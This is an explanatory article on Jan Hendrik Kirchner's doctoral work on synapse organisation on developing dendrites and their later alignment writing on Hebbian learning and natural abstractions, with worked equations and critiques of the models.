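# Jan Hendrik Kirchner's neuroscience research and their move into AI alignment

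## How Kirchner moved from brain research to AI alignment

Jan Hendrik Kirchner is an AI researcher at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude language models. They came to AI from computational neuroscience, the study of the nervous system through mathematical and computer models, and wrote a doctoral thesis on how the brain wires itself in early life. Between the doctorate and Anthropic, they worked on the alignment team at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. They have also argued in public about whether knowing how brains work helps make AI safe. The order of events alone doesn't show whether their brain research shaped their alignment research.

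AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what people intend and value. Developers train modern systems on examples and scores rather than writing their behavior line by line. The examples and scores capture what people want only imperfectly, so a system can do well in training and still pursue something its developers never intended.

A neuron is a cell that collects signals from other cells and fires, sending an electrical pulse onward, when the combined input is strong enough. It influences the next neuron through a junction called a synapse, and the strength of that influence is the synapse's efficacy, or weight. Most inputs arrive on the neuron's dendrites, the branches that extend from its cell body. In a review of dendrites, Gjorgjieva and Kirchner explain that an excitatory synapse usually pushes the receiving cell towards firing, while an inhibitory one usually holds it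 back.

Synaptic plasticity is change in the strength or existence of synapses, driven partly by neural activity. Kirchner, who posts as Jan on LessWrong, a forum for discussion of AI risk, complained in comments there that people outside neuroscience underrate the role of gaining and losing synapses in learning. A brain adjusts the weights of its connections, but it also prunes bad ones and grows new ones. The altered circuit then produces slightly different activity, which alters the circuit again.

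### Cognitive science and the doctorate

Kirchner's first degree was in cognitive science, which treats the mind as a system that processes information. They mentioned the degree in a comment during an argument with the researcher Steven Byrnes about how much of the brain's organization is innate, and there they also described how they saw neuroscience and cognitive science as differing. In their account, a neuroscientist starts from the brain's actual parts, describes how they interact, and tries to show that this is enough to produce a mind. A cognitive scientist proposes an abstract system, shows that it can do what the mind does, and then has to find its components in the brain.

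Kirchner also did some AI programming as an undergraduate. In a footnote to *Via productiva—my writing and productivity framework*, an essay about their working habits, Kirchner recalls a contest in which student teams wrote programs to play games whose rules the programs received only at the start of play. Some rivals included many tricks for guessing which game it was. Kirchner's team read the programming language's documentation closely, wrote a very fast version of alpha-beta search (a standard method for looking ahead through possible moves), and won by a wide margin. Kirchner calls this the peak of their research career, presumably as a joke.

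Kirchner then did a doctorate at the Max Planck Institute for Brain Research in Frankfurt, where Julijana Gjorgjieva led a group on computation in neural circuits. *Wiring up neural circuits at subcellular precision*, the institute's press release on the pair's 2021 paper about synapses on dendrites, describes Kirchner as Gjorgjieva's graduate student. The work was under way by 2018, the date of the earliest conference posters listed in the thesis. The Technical University of Munich, where Gjorgjieva also had a post, awarded the degree. Kirchner submitted the thesis on 18 May 2022, and the university accepted it on 8 November.

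Genes do not specify every connection in the brain, so neural activity has to do some of the wiring. Much of that wiring happens before an animal has much to see. A newborn mouse, for example, keeps its eyes shut for about two weeks, but during that time its retina produces spontaneous activity that travels to the visual cortex. In the thesis *Activity-dependent plasticity in the developing cortex* (2022), Kirchner asked what this activity does to the developing circuit, first for synapses on a single dendrite and then for networks of neurons, and finally examined a hormone that alters the activity itself.

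The hormone study gives a fair idea of what the day-to-day work involved. Paloma Maldonado, Kirchner and their colleagues studied oxytocin, which the body releases during maternal care. When they applied it to the visual cortex of young mice, spontaneous network events became about half as frequent, and the activity of different neurons became less correlated. Recordings from individual cells pointed to one class of inhibitory neuron, which oxytocin made easier to excite. To test whether that change could account for the whole pattern, the team built a simulated network and imitated the hormone by raising the resting voltage of a quarter of the inhibitory neurons. The excitatory neurons fired much less and their activity became less correlated, and the drop in correlation varied with the distance between cells much as it had in the mice. The simulation showed that the proposed mechanism would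 be enough to produce the pattern, though it could not rule out other mechanisms in the brain.

Kirchner describes that approach, putting into a model only what is essential to produce the phenomenon, as the methodological core of the thesis. In the closing section, which defends the approach, they cite machine-learning research in which systems that face many different tasks develop learning routines that carry over to new ones. They also cite research suggesting that neural networks generalize well because they have a built-in bias towards solutions that are simple in the sense of being mathematically concise, not of having few parts. Kirchner then asks whether brain development might have a similar bias, which would explain why small models capture so much of it. The analogy is loose, and Kirchner offers it only as a hint. It applies ideas from AI to neuroscience, whereas their later posts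 on concepts go in the opposite direction, and Kirchner does not discuss alignment in the section.

### Alignment writing during the doctorate

By then Kirchner was already writing about alignment elsewhere. They open the essay *Via productiva* by asking how they manage to write an essay every week "despite finishing my Ph.D." The essay mentions DeepMind's programming system AlphaCode, unveiled in February 2022, which places it close to the submission of the thesis that May.

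Its main advice is to avoid what Kirchner calls Hydra problems, after the monster that grew two heads for each one Heracles cut off. Their test is to count how many new subproblems each step creates. If the number stays above one, the approach is probably wrong, or at least infeasible. Most of the examples come from ordinary research, such as fitting the wrong statistical model to data and then trying one adjustment after another. In a footnote, though, Kirchner predicts that "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK) will turn out to be a Hydra. ELK is the alignment problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when its human overseers cannot check the answer. Kirchner thought each partial answer seemed to make the problem more complicated. They had already tried the problem themselves, in a post connecting ELK to an earlier puzzle about a greedy doctor.

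Another footnote recommends running several projects in parallel, so that researchers can shelve the ones that don't work. Kirchner means this as general advice about research, but it also reasonably describes what Kirchner was doing.

The most technical of the alignment posts from this period is probably *Inferring utility functions from locally non-transitive preferences*, from early 2022. A utility function assigns every option a number, with higher numbers for more preferred options. But someone may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and no assignment of numbers can reproduce that loop. Kirchner trained a neural network on pairwise comparisons to find a utility function that fits such preferences as well as possible. Readers objected that a network was overkill and that a scoring scheme like chess's Elo ratings would do. Kirchner agreed that this was true for the small example in the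 post and that they should have included such a scheme as a baseline. But an Elo-like scheme gives every new option the same starting score, whereas a network can score a new option based on its resemblance to ones it has already ranked. Kirchner also wanted to show the connection with the usual setting for preference learning, where developers train a model on human judgments and need it to generalize to cases nobody has judged. Another commenter doubted that a utility function was the right way to represent inconsistent preferences, and Kirchner had no firm answer to this.

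Unlike any of this, the argument with Byrnes draws on the biology of the thesis. Kirchner brought up the retina's spontaneous activity, and what happens to mice when it goes wrong, in a discussion that was ultimately about AI safety. Kirchner also joined a team at the AI Safety Camp, a program for small-group safety projects, to prepare a report on the state of the field.

The dated posts in the archive of Kirchner's blog, *On Brains, Minds, And Their Possible Uses*, pick up on 22 November 2022, two weeks after Munich accepted the thesis, with one in which Kirchner and Samuel Nellessen introduce a series on Hebbian learning and shared concepts. A post on a toy model of language models followed on 3 January 2023, and one involving reward models on 23 January. The archive then has no posts until June 2025. Since the blog resumed, it has mostly covered subjects other than the brain, including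 AI assistants, the pricing of goods and the statistics of extreme values.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

The dates of the two later jobs are harder to establish than those of the thesis. Kirchner's LessWrong profile still describes them as a doctoral student in Frankfurt, although it lists posts from 2025 and 2026. Foresight Institute's profile, *Jan Kirchner*, places them at Anthropic but gives no starting dates. It credits them with contributions to the GPT-4 technical report (2023), *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), *Prover-verifier games* (2024), *Humanity's last exam* (2025) and *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). OpenAI published the GPT-4 report in March 2023, so Kirchner had probably joined OpenAI by then, within months of finishing the doctorate.

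Kirchner was still at OpenAI when they spoke at a workshop on whole brain emulation, the project of reproducing a brain's workings in software. The contents list of the Foresight Institute's *2024 WBE Workshop report* (2024) includes a talk by "Jan Kirchner, OpenAI" on neurotechnology and weak-to-strong generalization, in which a smaller model supervises a more capable one. The paper on auditing came largely from Anthropic and appeared in March 2025. This suggests that Kirchner changed employers during 2024 or in the first weeks of 2025, though a credit on a paper is not firm evidence of employment.

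### The reasons for the change

Kirchner may well have explained their move to AI alignment in an interview on Offspring Magazine, the podcast of the Max Planck Society's network of doctoral researchers, PhDnet. The episode, *Neuroscience, AI & OpenAI*, was made while Kirchner was at OpenAI. Its notes are undated, but it came out before 2 February 2024, the date of a later episode. The notes list Kirchner's career path, how they applied to OpenAI, and their work on the alignment team as topics, but don't include a reason for the move.

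The other sources quoted so far don't explain the move either. *Via productiva* describes how Kirchner works, but not why they might want to work on something different. In the thesis acknowledgments, Kirchner thanks supervisors, family, friends and colleagues but doesn't mention future plans. In its profile, Foresight says only that Kirchner "previously" studied neuroscience and cognitive science.

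Two of Kirchner's remarks about neuroscience are not enough to establish that they left out of disappointment with the field or alarm about AI. In the exchange with Byrnes, Kirchner remarked that a lot of big-picture neuroscience is "not even wrong," which seems to suggest they were ready to leave. But the closing section of their thesis, from the same year, sets out to make the case for optimism about the future of neuroscience, as if they meant to stay. Kirchner presented neither remark as an explanation of their career.

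Part of Kirchner's doctoral research was still being published well after they had moved into AI. The last chapter of the thesis describes several unfinished projects, including a model in which dendrites grow and retract as they gain and lose synapses. The model builds on a rule for stabilizing and removing synapses that Kirchner and Gjorgjieva had published in 2021. Kirchner, Gjorgjieva and L. Euler presented a poster about the model at a conference in Lisbon in 2022. The final version of the paper appeared in 2025, when Kirchner had been working in AI for about two years. Journals are slow, so the date doesn't mean that Kirchner was still researching dendrites in their spare time.

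## How synapses organize themselves on a dendrite

The rule behind the growth model began as an attempt to explain why synapses are organized differently in ferrets and mice. Each synapse in the visual cortex has a receptive field, the part and pattern of the visual scene to which it responds. Often, a synapse is most active when an edge at a certain tilt, or orientation, crosses its part of the scene. In ferrets, synapses close together on a dendrite tend to prefer the same orientation. In mice they don't, but they do respond to overlapping parts of the scene. Both are examples of synaptic clustering, in which synapses with similar activity or stimulus preferences group together on the same stretch of dendrite. In *Emergence of local and global synaptic organization on cortical dendrites*, Kirchner and Gjorgjieva (2021) asked whether a single learning process, active before the animal can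 see, could produce both.

### The molecular model

The model mainly involves two forms of one protein. The mature form, brain-derived neurotrophic factor (BDNF), strengthens synapses and helps neurons survive. The immature form, proBDNF, weakens synapses and can kill neurons. The enzyme MMP9 turns proBDNF into BDNF by cutting it.

Suppose a burst of activity reaches one synapse but not its neighbor a few micrometers (µm, thousandths of a millimeter) away. The burst releases MMP9 at the active synapse and lets calcium into the dendrite. The calcium spreads along the branch, and wherever it arrives, the dendrite releases both forms of the protein, 45% as BDNF and the rest as proBDNF. At the active synapse, MMP9 converts enough proBDNF to make BDNF the majority, and the synapse strengthens. The silent neighbor gets the same mixture but no MMP9, so proBDNF remains the majority and the synapse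 weakens. A synapse much farther away gets hardly any calcium and barely changes.

The signals fade over several hundred milliseconds, so activity doesn't have to coincide exactly. When Kirchner and Gjorgjieva simulated bursts on both sides of a synapse, bursts less than about a second apart strengthened it and longer gaps weakened it. This matched measurements from the visual system of young mice. The rule is a form of Hebbian learning, in which a connection strengthens when the neurons on both sides are active together. Kirchner's later work on concepts uses a different Hebbian rule, with weight decay.

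### The simplified rule

Kirchner and Gjorgjieva then removed the molecules. They assumed that both forms of the protein follow the calcium level almost instantly, and they kept only the leading effect of MMP9. That left

change in efficacy = post × (pre − offset)

*Pre* is a fading record of the synapse's recent activity and stands in for MMP9. *Post* is a fading record of activity on the surrounding stretch of dendrite, including the synapse itself, and stands in for calcium. A neighboring synapse at distance d contributes to *post* in proportion to its efficacy and to exp(−d²/2σ²), where σ is 6 µm. *Offset* is a constant that reflects the excess of proBDNF over BDNF in the mixture. It equals (1 − 2η)/(2(1 − η)), where η is BDNF's share, or about 0.09 when η is 45%.

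The table is a worked example of one burst at one synapse. The values of pre and post at the active synapse are invented, the offset is rounded to 0.1, and all synapses have equal efficacy. The fall-off with distance comes from the model.

| Synapse | Post | Pre | Change in efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 1.00 | 0.3 | +0.20 |
| Silent, 6 µm away | 0.61 | 0 | −0.06 |
| Silent, 20 µm away | 0.004 | 0 | −0.0004 |

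A synapse loses little when one neighbor fires without it, but the losses add up when it has many neighbors. If the active synapse has four neighbors, each about 6 µm away, and all five fire together, post at the active synapse rises to 3.44 and the synapse gains about 0.69. If all five fire at different times instead, the synapse gains 0.20 from its own burst and loses about 0.06 from each of its neighbors' bursts, so it ends up slightly weaker. With only one such neighbor, it would still end up stronger.

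Kirchner describes this way of simplifying in an essay on BDNF, *A Brief Excursion Into Molecular Neuroscience*. They start with a complicated diagram of BDNF signaling. They group components that do similar things, such as two kinds of channel that both admit calcium, let a single item stand for each group, and then sort the events into a rough order in time. This discards detail, but Kirchner argues that it makes it possible to ask what the process is for, such as why a synapse would release a protein that strengthens it along with one that weakens it. Kirchner answers that the mixture works as a probe. What happens to it depends on how much enzyme is around, which depends on how active the sending neuron has been.

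Kirchner also warns in the essay that this account is uncertain. Neurons contain very little proBDNF, which makes experiments difficult. Most of the recent supporting papers came from a few research groups, and Kirchner had met people at conferences who doubted the whole story. In a footnote, Kirchner says that not all of their research depends on this possibly shaky assumption, because the molecular equations reduce to a simpler system that is common in computational neuroscience.

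Kirchner and Gjorgjieva list several other molecular pathways that could produce the same rule, which is a fair defense of it. But if many pathways would produce it, the rule's success in producing clusters is not much evidence for the proBDNF explanation.

One step in the chemistry has gained direct support since then. In *BDNF-driven synaptic plasticity requires autocrine matrix metalloproteinase–9 activity*, Legutko, Bijoch and colleagues (2025) stimulated single synapses on cultured rat neurons. Activity of the enzyme MMP9 rose around the stimulated synapse but not around its neighbors. In a solution without cells, MMP9 also cut proBDNF into BDNF, while a disabled version of the enzyme did not. However, Legutko and colleagues note that neurons convert most of their proBDNF before releasing it, which may leave little for MMP9 to act on outside the cell. The neighboring synapses also kept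 their size, whereas the model predicts that they would weaken. This is only weak evidence against the model, because size is a proxy for efficacy and the neurons came from the hippocampus, not the visual cortex.

### Correlation and crowding

Kirchner and Gjorgjieva tested how the rule affects many synapses at once by scattering them at random along a straight branch and giving every pair the same input correlation, from 0 for unrelated activity to 1 for identical activity. Above a correlation of about 0.32, synapses stabilize however crowded the branch is. Below that, the outcome depends on crowding. On a sparse branch, each synapse gains more from its own bursts than it loses to its neighbors, so it survives. On a dense branch, the losses exceed the gains and the synapses compete. Chance fluctuations weaken some of them until they fall silent, which thins out the branch until the rest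 can stabilize.

The break-even correlation on a crowded branch is c* = (κS − 1)/(S − 1), where κ is the 0.32 just mentioned and S is roughly the number of synapses within reach of the calcium, or √(2π) × 6 µm × synapse density. At 0.5 synapses per µm, S is about 7.5 and c* is about 0.22. At around one synapse every 5 µm, c* drops to zero and even uncorrelated synapses survive.

Kirchner and Gjorgjieva compared this with recordings from 352 synapses on 11 cells in the visual cortex of young mice, which Winnubst and colleagues had published in 2015. Synapses that were out of sync with neighbors less than 12 µm away later transmitted less often, while synchrony with synapses 12 to 24 µm away made little difference. The simulation used density in place of distance, with 0.5 synapses per µm (one every 2 µm) representing nearby synapses and 0.05 per µm (one every 20 µm) representing distant ones.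 Densely packed synapses weakened at low correlation and strengthened at high correlation, while sparse ones stabilized at any correlation.

The two plots have a similar shape but show slightly different quantities. The experimental points show the average change in how often synapses transmitted, whereas the simulation tracks efficacy, which started at 0.9 out of a maximum of 1 and so had little room to rise. The comparison is also not an independent test, because the same 2015 study was one of the two on which Kirchner and Gjorgjieva based their molecular model.

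### Why ferrets and mice differ

Before the eyes open, the spontaneous retinal activity that Kirchner brought up in the argument with Byrnes travels in sweeps called retinal waves. Kirchner and Gjorgjieva simulated six hours of these waves and played them in a loop. They gave each synapse a filter with one positive and one negative strip, so that it fired mostly when a wave with the right orientation and direction crossed its patch of the scene. Whenever a synapse's efficacy fell below 0.02, the program replaced it with a new one with a random position and orientation.

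When the simulation used values from the ferret, neighboring synapses came to share an orientation within two simulated weeks. About 60% of the original synapses lasted the whole time. These were more alike than expected by chance, and they formed a scaffold around which the replacements settled. Replacing the waves with white noise produced no clusters, because white noise doesn't consistently activate nearby receptive fields together. A learning rule based on millisecond timing also produced no clusters, because the bursts of early development are much slower.

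For the mouse, Kirchner and Gjorgjieva changed only two numbers. They widened the receptive fields from 13.4° to 20° and increased the spread of the field centers on a single neuron from 5.3° to 26°. They increased the spread because a mouse's visual cortex is about five times smaller than a ferret's, but its neurons have dendrites of similar size, so each neuron draws on a much larger region of the visual scene. With these values, the synapses clustered by receptive field overlap and not by orientation.

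On a ferret neuron, the synapses' receptive fields almost completely overlap from the start, so whether two synapses fire in the same wave depends mostly on the tilt they prefer. On a mouse neuron, the fields' centers are so scattered that two synapses can prefer the same tilt and still respond to quite different places. A shared tilt therefore does little to make them fire together. Synapses with overlapping fields fire together more often there, and the rule keeps them as neighbors.

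The macaque provides a partial check on the model. Its receptive fields are small, about 2° across, and other researchers had recently found clustering by orientation in macaques, as the model predicts. The check is partial because Kirchner and Gjorgjieva had to infer the spread of the field centers from the size of the macaque's cortex.

The simulations described so far left out the rest of the neuron. When a neuron fires, the electrical pulse also travels back into its dendrites and lets in more calcium. Kirchner and Gjorgjieva added this back-propagating action potential to a digital reconstruction of a real neuron, and made it weaken with distance from the cell body. Synapses near the cell body now had to fire in step with the neuron, while those farther out still only had to match their neighbors.

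With the ferret values, the inner branches took on the neuron's preferred orientation and the outer ones varied. With the mouse values, the inner synapses had receptive fields near the center of the neuron's own field and the outer synapses' fields were more spread out, as experimenters had seen in real mice. The simulated mouse neuron also had too many synapses tuned at right angles to the neuron's preferred orientation in one part of the visual field. Kirchner and Gjorgjieva suggest that the experiments may have sampled too few synapses, or that mice prune such connections after their eyes open.

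### What the model explains and what it predicts

Kirchner and Gjorgjieva took many of the model's values from published measurements, though not always from the right tissue. The decay time for MMP9 comes from a line of cancer cells and the BDNF share from the hippocampus. They tuned other values, including MMP9's efficiency, so that synapses would compete at realistic densities. The sizes and spreads of the receptive fields come from the same adult ferret and mouse studies that reported the clustering they wanted to explain. But those numbers don't specify which feature the synapses should cluster by, so the switch from orientation to overlap is a real result, even though it explains facts that were already known.

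The model also predicts that, in the ferret, the branches whose synapses all share the neuron's orientation should lie near the cell body, a detail missing from the earlier experiments. It predicts larger clusters when calcium spreads farther. Experiments that Kirchner and Gjorgjieva cite had already shown that upsetting the balance between BDNF and proBDNF, by adding either one to neurons in a dish, abolishes clustering within minutes. The model's clusters survive changes to most parameters, but not to the offset, which depends on this balance. If BDNF's share rises from 45% to 50%, the offset is zero and no synapse can weaken.

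A larger uncertainty is whether early clusters last. The model describes development, but most of the clustering it reproduces was observed in adult animals. In their 2022 review, *Emergence of synaptic organization and computation in dendrites*, Kirchner and Gjorgjieva say that experimenters could not yet follow the same synapses from early development into adulthood. They distinguish clusters, which span tens of micrometers, from "dendritic maps," which are gradients along whole branches, and report only limited evidence of maps in early development. The function of these maps is also unclear. In one experiment they cite, removing all of a neuron's basal or apical dendrites (those at its base or those rising from its top) left its preferences unchanged.

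The closest thing to a test of the rule so far came two years later, when Leighton, Cheyne and Lohmann (2024) published *Clustered synapses develop in distinct dendritic domains in visual cortex*. They made new recordings from 12 dendrites in mice aged 8 to 13 days, just before their eyes opened, and mapped 354 synapses. Synapses that were active together with neighbors within 10 µm tended to stay as active or become more active during the recording, while those that were not in sync with their neighbors tended to become less active. The rule predicts this pattern, but the evidence is correlational because the experimenters didn't control which synapses fired together. Lohmann had also worked on the 2015 recordings, so the support still comes from one laboratory.

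Leighton and colleagues also found that synapses in the younger mice were bunched into separate stretches with almost bare dendrite between them. Clusters around highly active synapses covered 27% of the dendrite at 8 to 10 days and 61% at 12 to 13 days. The 2021 simulations began with synapses scattered along the whole branch, so they don't explain this pattern. The recordings also don't test the more distinctive parts of the model, because the team blocked action potentials to see the synapses, which prevented any effect of back-propagation, and did not measure receptive fields.

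### Dendrites that grow

In *Dendritic growth and synaptic organization from activity-independent cues and local activity-dependent plasticity*, Kirchner, Euler and colleagues (2025) applied the same rule to dendrites that change shape. They placed nine cell bodies on a flat sheet among 1,500 potential synapses, which each give off a signal that attracts growing branches. When a branch reaches one, a synapse forms, and the rule then strengthens or weakens it. If the synapse becomes too weak, it detaches and the branch retracts to the nearest stable synapse, the last fork or the cell body.

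The number of synapses overshot, fell and then settled, as it does in the developing cortex. This happened because branches grow quickly and synaptic efficacy changes slowly, so poorly matched synapses accumulate before the rule removes them. Kirchner and colleagues did not program the phases separately. The potential synapses belonged to five groups, each with its own pattern of activity. After nine simulated hours, the dendrites had connected to the groups almost at random. After 72 hours, a typical dendrite kept synapses mainly from two or three groups.

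Raising BDNF's share from 46.5% to 49% produced larger dendrites with more synapses but no preference among the groups. Lowering it to 43% produced smaller dendrites with stronger preferences. The changes in dendrite size and synapse number agree with experiments in which researchers exposed real neurons to BDNF or proBDNF.

The simulated neurons are flat, have no apical trunk (the main branch rising towards the surface of the cortex) and never fire, so there is no back-propagation. Calcium also spreads much farther. Kirchner and colleagues list a σ of 200 µm, compared with 6 µm in 2021. The sheet is only 185 µm wide, so a synapse affects others across most of the dendrite. The results are therefore more informative about which inputs a whole dendrite keeps than about how clusters form within a few micrometers.

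## Can a brain learning rule explain shared concepts?

The dendrite models are about which synapses a neuron keeps. In November 2022, Kirchner and Samuel Nellessen began a series of posts about what a neuron learns from its inputs, written with AI alignment in mind. The introduction to *Hebbian Natural Abstractions*, which they wrote as "Sam and Jan," includes an imaginary conversation between an AI and a person who values trees. The person points to the trees in the backyard, and the AI takes this to mean only those trees. The person then points to some trees next door, and the AI discovers that one of them is papier-mâché. The person is trying to convey the general concept of a tree, which includes trees they have never seen and excludes fakes that fooled them.

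The alignment researcher John Wentworth calls this the pointers problem. An AI should act on the things a person values, rather than on the person's possibly mistaken beliefs about them. But the person can only pick out those things using concepts in their own head, so the AI's concepts have to match the person's. Trees stand in for human values here. If an AI's concept of a happy person is slightly off, it might mistake a fixed grin for happiness.

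People seldom have this trouble with each other. Two people from different cultures can talk about trees without defining them. Nellessen and Kirchner suggest this is because people's brains form similar concepts by observing the world. An AI that formed its concepts the same way might understand what people mean much more easily.

Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis goes further, predicting that many kinds of mind will converge on roughly the same high-level concepts. According to LessWrong's *Natural Abstraction* page, the hypothesis starts from the claim that most systems affect distant things in ways that a short summary can capture. For example, predicting what a gas will do to its surroundings requires its temperature, pressure and volume, but not the position of every molecule. Under the hypothesis, these summaries are the concepts people ordinarily use, and very different minds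 will find them too. If so, developers could look for the concept of a tree inside an AI instead of defining it, though they would still have to make the AI care about trees.

Wentworth had approached the hypothesis through information theory. Nellessen and Kirchner wanted to support it with neuroscience, by explaining how brains form such summaries and then collecting evidence that they do. In an author's note, Nellessen calls the series "my (Sam's) main research project" and credits Kirchner with guidance and some of the original ideas.

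### What one neuron learns

The mathematics is in the second post, from 25 December 2022. It uses a simpler Hebbian rule than the one for dendrites, with no distances or molecules. Many inputs, with activities x, reach one neuron through synapses with weights w. The neuron's output y is the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its weight. The rule is

τΔw = xy − ρw

The term xy strengthens a synapse when its input and the neuron are active together, and ρw shrinks every weight in proportion to its size. The constant τ sets how fast the weights change.

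Nellessen and Kirchner measure each input relative to its average. Substituting the formula for y and averaging over many inputs gives τΔw = Cw − ρw, where C is the covariance matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of inputs varies together. When the weights stop changing, Cw = ρw, so w is an eigenvector of C, a direction that C scales without turning, and ρ is its eigenvalue, the scaling factor. Nellessen and Kirchner cite work by Erkki Oja to argue that the weights will line up with the eigenvector that has the largest eigenvalue. This is the first principal component, the direction in which the inputs vary most. The neuron's output then preserves as much of the variation in its inputs as a single weighted sum can.

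Suppose two inputs each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.8. Then C = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]]. Its eigenvectors are the shared pattern (1, 1), in which both inputs rise together, and the opposed pattern (1, −1), in which one rises as the other falls. Their eigenvalues are 1.8 and 0.2 respectively, so the neuron should come to weight both inputs equally.

Whether the rule's decay term stops the weights from growing forever depends on ρ. In the averaged equation, each pattern in the weights grows or shrinks at a rate of (eigenvalue − ρ)/τ. The post presents the rule as stable and illustrates this with a simulation of 250 steps. The table covers a time of 5τ for a neuron that starts with weights (1, 0), an equal mixture of the two patterns.

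| ρ | Shared part (starts at 0.5) | Opposed part (starts at 0.5) | Final weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.3 | 0.009 | (27.3, 27.3) |
| 1.8 | 0.5 | 0.0002 | (0.5, 0.5) |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.00006 | (0.18, 0.18) |

The two weights become almost equal in every row, so the neuron finds the main direction. Decay affects only the size of the weights, because it shrinks both patterns at the same rate. The weights shrink to zero if ρ is above 1.8, grow without limit if it is below 1.8, and hold steady only at exactly 1.8. A real neuron has no obvious way to match its decay rate so precisely to the statistics of its inputs.

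Oja's rule, which the post cites as an alternative, solves this by replacing ρ with y², so decay strengthens as the neuron's output grows. In the example, the weights then settle at about (0.71, 0.71), or at the same values with both signs reversed. Nellessen and Kirchner say that other rules lead to equivalent results. They are right about the direction of the weights in this example, but wrong to claim that the rule they chose is stable.

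### Neurons connected to each other

The second result is about neurons in the same layer that all connect to one another. The rule for the connection between neurons i and j is τΔwᵢⱼ = xᵢxⱼ − ρwᵢⱼ. Nellessen and Kirchner assume that signals from the previous layer dominate the neurons' activity x, so the connections within the layer barely affect it. The weights then settle at W = C/ρ, and this time they are stable for any positive ρ, because larger weights don't increase the activity that strengthens them.

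With the same C and ρ = 2, W is [[0.5, 0.4], [0.4, 0.5]]. One pass through these connections turns the shared signal (1, 1) into (0.9, 0.9) and the opposed signal (1, −1) into (0.1, −0.1). Both signals shrink, but the shared one is now nine times as large as the opposed one. If the activity keeps circulating while the input stays on, the shared signal grows to 10 times its original size and the opposed one to 1.1 times. But the connections would then contribute far more to the activity than the input does, which contradicts the assumption behind W = C/ρ.

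Nellessen and Kirchner interpret this as a way to amplify signals that appear in several inputs and suppress those that are probably spurious. That is reasonable when the inputs' errors are independent. But a disturbance that affects both inputs would get through as easily as a real object, and the circuit would partly suppress a real event that only one input picked up.

### From components to concepts

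Nellessen and Kirchner don't claim to have derived the concept of a tree. They describe the mathematics as a first approximation and as standard introductory material in computational neuroscience. They also note that their picture of the brain, in which signals pass up through a series of layers, leaves out feedback and the mixing of different senses. They planned to connect the variation a neuron preserves with the information it carries in later posts, which would have brought the argument closer to Wentworth's.

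The first principal component of small patches of natural photographs is roughly overall brightness, which is a useful summary but far from a concept like "tree." Adding layers doesn't help if every neuron computes a weighted sum, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is still a weighted sum. Adding neurons doesn't help either if they all receive the same inputs and follow the same rule, because they all learn the same component. The network needs a mechanism that makes its neurons differ, such as inhibition between them, and a nonlinearity that lets them treat a bare oak and a leafy palm as the same kind of thing.

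The summary also depends on the senses, so two learners can follow the rule perfectly in the same world and still form different summaries of it. Suppose a second learner observes the same two sources, but its first sensor is twice as sensitive. Its covariance matrix is [[4, 1.6], [1.6, 1]], and its weights line up with about (1, 0.43) instead of (1, 1).

In *Abstractions are not Natural* (2024), Alfred Harwood makes a broader version of this objection, arguing that minds share concepts only if they have similar senses, environments, constraints and goals. Harwood illustrates the role of goals with a game on a grid of 36 black and white pixels. A player who scores points for making the top half black and the bottom half white will find it useful to think in halves, while an otherwise identical player who scores for a white rim and a black center will think in terms of rim and center. One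 commenter defends the hypothesis, but only for systems whose goals demand fairly general abilities. The commenter argues that such systems need nearly all the natural concepts in their environment, while narrower ones need only a few, and accepts that a failure to converge across different goals would count against the hypothesis.

The Hebbian neuron has no goal, so the pixel game doesn't apply to it directly. The lack of a goal also limits its relevance to human values, which probably depend on people's needs and social instincts as well as on regularities in what they observe. A good summary of a scene may leave out what makes the scene fair or cruel.

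One reader of the introduction objected that people care about particular things, and mostly not about "human values" as a concept. The reply was that a concept of what humans value would include those things, so transferring it to an AI would be enough. This helps with what the AI knows, but doesn't explain why it would act on that knowledge. Another reader pointed to research on folk taxonomy, the way cultures classify living things. Most preliterate cultures apparently have a word for "tree" but not for "plant" or "animal," and build broader and narrower categories from that middle level. This supports the idea that people share the concept of a tree, but suggests that they do not all share the broader categories.

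Language models also learn by a different rule. Developers train them by gradient descent, which measures the error in the model's prediction of the next piece of text and adjusts every weight to reduce it. A Hebbian synapse changes based only on the activity of the neurons it connects. The two methods can give similar results in simple cases. For example, if a linear network has to reconstruct its input after compressing it through a narrow layer, gradient descent finds the same main directions of variation as Hebbian learning. But language models are not linear, and the summaries that help predict text may not be the ones that preserve the most variation.

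Kirchner had considered this difference in *Serendipitous connections*, an essay that applies ideas from AI to the visual system. They suggested the brain might use an approximation to backpropagation, the usual way to calculate the adjustments for gradient descent. If so, brains and language models would have more in common than the Hebbian posts assume, but that approximation would have to explain the shared concepts.

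More recent theory avoids the problem by not assuming a learning rule. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents that make the same predictions about their environment but explain them with different hidden variables, and give conditions that guarantee a translation from one agent's variables to the other's. Condensation, Sam Eisenstat's theory of how descriptions of the world divide into concepts, has a similar aim. According to *Condensation and Relevance*, agents that agree on some observations, such as scientific instrument readings, should also share many abstract concepts, given some further assumptions. Kirchner has returned to the subject through condensation. Their LessWrong profile lists a post called "Elementary Condensation," and *Research Directions in Condensation* recommends a 2026 post by Kirchner as background.

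### The missing evidence and a short note

Nellessen and Kirchner promised to present the evidence from neuroscience in their next post, but that post probably never appeared. LessWrong's list of posts about natural abstraction runs to September 2025 and includes only their two posts from 2022. Kirchner's move to OpenAI around that time may be part of the reason.

Kirchner covered some of the same ground in an undated note, *Neuroscience and Natural Abstractions*. Neurons that respond to edges at a particular angle exist in fruit flies, pigeons, turtles and macaques. The fruit fly is probably the most informative example, because the other three are vertebrates and could share the trait through common ancestry. Many features of nervous systems are also optimal solutions to the tasks they perform, and artificial networks that approach human performance develop representations resembling those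 in brains.

Kirchner then gives examples of variation between species. Only some species have orientation pinwheels, which are patches of visual cortex where the preferred angle changes steadily around a central point. Reptiles have a three-layered cortex, and synapses cluster differently in ferrets and mice. Kirchner concludes that broad principles recur across species, while the details depend on anatomy, genetic lineage and ecology.

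This is a sensible reading of the biology, but the alignment argument needs a stronger claim. Kirchner's own ferret and mouse simulations showed that a shared learning rule doesn't guarantee a shared result. The examples that recur most widely are also simple ones, such as edges, and "happy person" is a much more complex concept.

### The visual system as a residual stream

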